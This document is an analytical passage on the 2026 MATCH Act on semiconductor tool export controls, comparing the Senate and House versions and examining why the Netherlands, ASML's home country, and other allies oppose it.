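House members gave allies more time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Republican Michael Baumgartner offered in June, differs from the Senate bill in several ways:

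| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after the bill becomes law | 240 days |
| Extension | One, of up to 90 days | One, of up to 60 days |
| Licences to sell covered tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing in covered factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Role of allies in choosing the tools | None specified | American officials must consult them |
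| Expiry | None | After five years |

An ally would have at most 240 days under the Senate text and 300 under the House text. Both limits include an extension, which an ally could get only if it were already taking concrete steps towards matching controls.

Under both texts, American officials would judge whether an ally's controls have the "same practical effect" as those the bill requires, so an ally would not have to copy American law. The Netherlands has no public equivalent of the Entity List, but it might pass if its officials refused every licence for the Chinese companies the bill covers. Its present practice of deciding case by case would probably fail. If American officials later found that an ally had materially weakened its controls, they would have to restore the American ones within 60 days. Neither text releases an ally from its controls if Washington loosens its own restrictions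 on chips.

### If an ally misses the deadline

Under the Senate bill, American officials would first have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. The House amendment omits this step. If an ally had not adopted all the required controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to act.

The department would then control the ally's tools directly, restrict the American components inside them, or do both. The bill would cover any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, however little, or a chip that officials presume was made with American technology. In 2019 a 25 per cent threshold kept ASML's EUV machine outside American jurisdiction, but hardly any modern tool would fall outside the new test. The House text also suggests removing licence exemptions for allied countries, such as the one that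 has protected ASML and Tokyo Electron since December 2024.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to apply the same countrywide controls to American tools, and ChinaTalk points out that no future administration could undo them on its own. This partly answers the allies' doubts about American credibility, because a president would need Congress to agree before trading these controls for magnets or soybeans. But the House version would last only five years, and neither version would stop a president from allowing AI chip sales.

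### From committee to the defence bill

The House bill moved quickly at first. It was introduced on 2 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The text before the committee that day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), already contained the 240-day deadline. An amendment dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which etch at very low temperatures, but kept the one on DUV lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

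Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence law that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Baumgartner's June amendment was one attempt. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that on 12 November the Republican chairs of three House committees called on Congress to include the MATCH Act and three other export control bills in the defence act.

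On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed for the bill, according to people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter. They said the bill had changed little. Negotiators had softened one provision so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, instead of being banned from servicing them outright. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, and the White House could still ask for changes.

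### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill since at least June, when it argued that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls as a matter of national sovereignty. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report, also quotes the Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes, who called the bill "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy".

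The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the government was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". The next day the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and that the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it. Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act*, which carries a report by the Dutch news agency ANP, describes broad support for him in the chamber.

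Sjoerdsma wanted Congress to separate the bill from the defence package, because he saw little chance that the package would fail. He also prepared for the bill to pass, saying that the Netherlands could not accept it in silence and that the EU should quickly examine how to protect itself from the law's effects. He did not say what protection he had in mind. In 1982 Britain and France ordered companies to ignore American controls on pipeline equipment, but ASML depends so heavily on American parts that a similar order could put its production at risk.

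The Dutch parliament wrote to the US Congress in early December. Members argued that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said existing agreements were enough to deal with concerns about advanced technology (Dagblad010, *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, 2026). He planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

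None of these statements included a threat to loosen existing Dutch controls. The Netherlands still barred exports of EUV machines to China and required licences for immersion DUV machines. Sjoerdsma and Jetten cited the strictness of Dutch controls as a reason for Congress to leave them alone, and relaxing the controls would have weakened that argument.

### Support in Europe, quiet in Japan

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said the EU shared the American aim of preventing the misuse of advanced technology, and that Greer was willing to keep discussing the matter, according to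 ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026).

Šefčovič insisted that European controls were effective and that there had been "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He may be right about illegal exports, but the sponsors object mainly to legal ones. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 may now be running in Chinese factories, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports. Chinese engineers have used such machines to make Huawei's AI chips.

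Germany has its own companies to protect. Zeiss supplies ASML with mirrors and lenses, and Trumpf supplies it with lasers. Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately. The House text names optics and lasers among the components that American officials should consider controlling. If officials did control them, Germany could face the same deadline as the Netherlands.

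French ministers were more cautious in public than the Dutch. Nicolas Forissier, the trade minister, said France was worried but would wait for Congress to decide. President Macron, standing beside Jetten in Paris, called for European solidarity with member states under economic pressure but did not mention the United States, according to Reuters' *Le Premier ministre néerlandais qualifie de « extrêmement imprudentes » les mesures*.

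A week before the ministers met, the United States announced new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU and Japan. The tariffs may have made European governments more willing to support the Dutch, so their support doesn't reliably show what they thought about export controls. The Commission was considering how to respond if the bill passed, and The Hague Insider's headline, *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026), suggests that its options included retaliation.

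Japan's government seems to have made no prominent public protest, although the bill would affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. It may have preferred to negotiate privately or been content to let the Dutch lead the opposition. The lack of public protest does not show that Japan would accept the controls, since it had declined to adopt the broader American restrictions in 2023.

### "Dat rijmt niet"

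During the debate of 26 November, Sjoerdsma complained that allies faced new restrictions on chipmaking equipment while the United States was sending "very high-grade AI chips" to China. "Dat rijmt niet" ("that doesn't add up"), he concluded. ANP described this as frustration over an apparent American double standard.

When the United States reversed its restriction on the H20 chip in July 2025, American critics predicted that the Dutch would give this sort of answer the next time Washington asked for tighter controls. Sixteen months later, a Dutch minister gave it in parliament. His remark is the best evidence so far that the chip sales made it harder for an allied government to defend new controls at home.

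Sjoerdsma's argument is weaker evidence that the sales caused Dutch opposition. The Netherlands had resisted the wider American controls since 2023, and ASML's chief executive had made almost the same complaint in December 2022, when Washington was tightening its chip controls. The government's main objection in June 2026 was about sovereignty. Sjoerdsma was also speaking to a parliament that already agreed with him, about a bill that would cost the country's largest technology company a great deal of money, and any minister in that position would have used the same argument.

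Nine days before Sjoerdsma spoke, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. American policy still allowed the sales, so his point about the policy was sound even if few chips were being shipped.

An American official could reply that the two policies fit together. If the purpose of selling chips is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, as Sacks argued, it makes sense to deny China the tools to make its own chips. But this is no fairer to the Dutch. American companies would win Chinese customers partly because ASML had given up its own customers there, and the US government would collect a quarter of the revenue.

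The administration approved the chip sales, whereas Congress wrote the MATCH Act, and many of the bill's supporters opposed the sales. The charge of a double standard therefore fits the administration much better than it fits those supporters. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wants to keep both chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Chris McGuire, who had criticised the H200 decision in detail, also endorsed the MATCH Act. The distinction may matter little to the Dutch, since the administration would enforce the law and could keep licensing chip sales.

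Sjoerdsma thought that events at Nvidia had turned opinion in Washington against the Dutch position. Jensen Huang's brief resignation, and the questions about a suspected Chinese spy that surrounded it, had made Congress more hostile to technology sales of every kind. The scandal at the American company, whose privileges the Dutch resented, thus added to support for the MATCH Act.

### The sponsors' reply

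Supporters of the bill think the current controls are unfair to American companies. The Vandenberg Coalition complains in its *STATEMENT* endorsing the bill that American toolmakers face restrictions while Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell and service tools in China. The United States adopted stricter controls before its allies did, in 2022, and gave them time to catch up. ChinaTalk describes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks this grace period is over.

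The sponsors' central aim is to stop adversaries from buying tools they cannot build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* similarly describes the bill as an attempt to close gaps that let China buy advanced tools from suppliers outside the United States.

The backfilling argument applies to Tokyo Electron's tools but hardly to ASML's lithography machines, which have no American competitor, so the sponsors have to justify banning its immersion machines on security grounds.

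Supporters of the MATCH Act have a reasonable security case, since China has already bought so many older immersion machines. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, thinks no other part of China's AI chip production would be as easy to restrict as DUV lithography, IO+ reports. China has no proven domestic machine that could replace ASML's in volume production, according to Tom's Hardware. A complete ban would therefore do more damage to China's chip production now than it would after Chinese toolmakers had caught up.

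### Which motive matters most?

**Sovereignty** is the objection that the most governments share. Portugal and Sweden would lose much less than the Netherlands if ASML lost its Chinese business, but any EU member might one day face an American law aimed at its own companies. Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands "draws a line" at the bill's extraterritorial effect. The Dutch government's actions in 2024 support his statement, since it took back licensing decisions on some of ASML's older machines from the United States that year.

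Concerns about sovereignty do not fully explain Dutch resistance, because the Netherlands could avoid American control over ASML by adopting equivalent rules of its own before the deadline, much as it did in 2024. Jetten's claim that existing agreements are enough suggests that his government also objects to the restrictions themselves.

ASML's revenue is an obvious reason for Dutch opposition. The company expects about 20 per cent of its sales to come from China in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. Estimates of the annual sales at risk range from $1–1.5 billion for servicing alone to $9 billion for all its Chinese business. The $9 billion figure is probably too high for the latest version of the bill, under which ASML might still get licences for servicing and could supply existing foreign-owned factories. Dutch criticism grew louder even as China's share of ASML's sales fell, which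 suggests that money was not the only concern. But the criticism may also have grown because the bill had become much more likely to pass.

**The fear of speeding up Chinese toolmaking** is harder to separate from concern about revenue, because ASML benefits from the argument. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October that the restrictions would accelerate China's development of competing technology. Critics of the bill add that Chinese chipmakers might take their machines apart and copy them if they could no longer get them serviced. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, replied that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market regardless.

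Both arguments have some support, since China's effort to replace foreign tools began before most of the controls, but the controls made it more urgent. The Dutch have been restricting EUV machines since 2019 despite the risk of encouraging Chinese competitors, so they evidently think some security concerns justify that risk.

Unequal treatment probably strengthened the opposition these other motives had created. It gives ministers an answer voters can easily understand, and it makes any concession to Washington look humiliating. IO+ reported in October that Dutch critics were already contrasting Nvidia's permission to sell in China with their own government's readiness to give in to American pressure.

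Fear of Chinese retaliation seems to have mattered less to the Dutch government. China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could be unable to obey both American and Chinese law. But after talks with Chinese ministers, Sjoerdsma had the impression that Beijing would not retaliate against the Netherlands, because it knew the decision lay with Washington. If he is right, the Dutch government has a reason to let the deadline pass and leave Washington to impose the controls, because China might blame the Netherlands if it adopted equivalent controls itself.

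### What the AI Overwatch Act could reveal

Congressional leaders agreed to put another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, into the same defence package. The act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips as powerful as the Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.

If unequal treatment is what troubles the allies most, a law that also limits American companies should make them more willing to negotiate. Other motives would lead to different reactions:

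| Main motive | Likely reaction to tighter American chip controls |
|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | More willing to discuss tighter controls on tools |
| Sovereignty | Still opposed to imposed controls, but perhaps willing to adopt national ones |
| ASML's revenue | Little change, because ASML would lose the same sales |
| Fear of Chinese toolmaking | Little change or stronger opposition, because Huawei would win customers and need more Chinese tools |

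The act would be an imperfect test because Washington already bars exports of Blackwell chips to China, so the law would mainly stop a president from permitting them later. The administration could still license the H200, the chip at the centre of the present complaint. A Dutch minister could therefore welcome the law and still call American policy inconsistent. The ban might also end after 18 months, while the House version of the MATCH Act would keep controls on allied toolmakers for five years.

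The two bills would become law together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Anger over the MATCH Act could outweigh any goodwill from the chip restrictions. The Dutch statements of late November and 2 December came before Scott's approval made both bills likely to pass, so they are weak evidence of how the Netherlands would respond to both.

The Dutch government's conduct during the negotiating period would be better evidence of its motives than the first public reactions. If it offered stricter licensing of immersion machines once American chip controls were in law, unequal treatment would seem to have been a real obstacle, which Washington had partly removed. If it offered the same controls only on condition that Congress dropped the extraterritorial provisions, sovereignty would be the better explanation. If it refused in both cases, it would more likely be protecting ASML's sales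 or worried about Chinese competitors. The test would be much clearer if Washington also ended H200 licences, because the Dutch could then no longer cite American chip sales as a reason to refuse.
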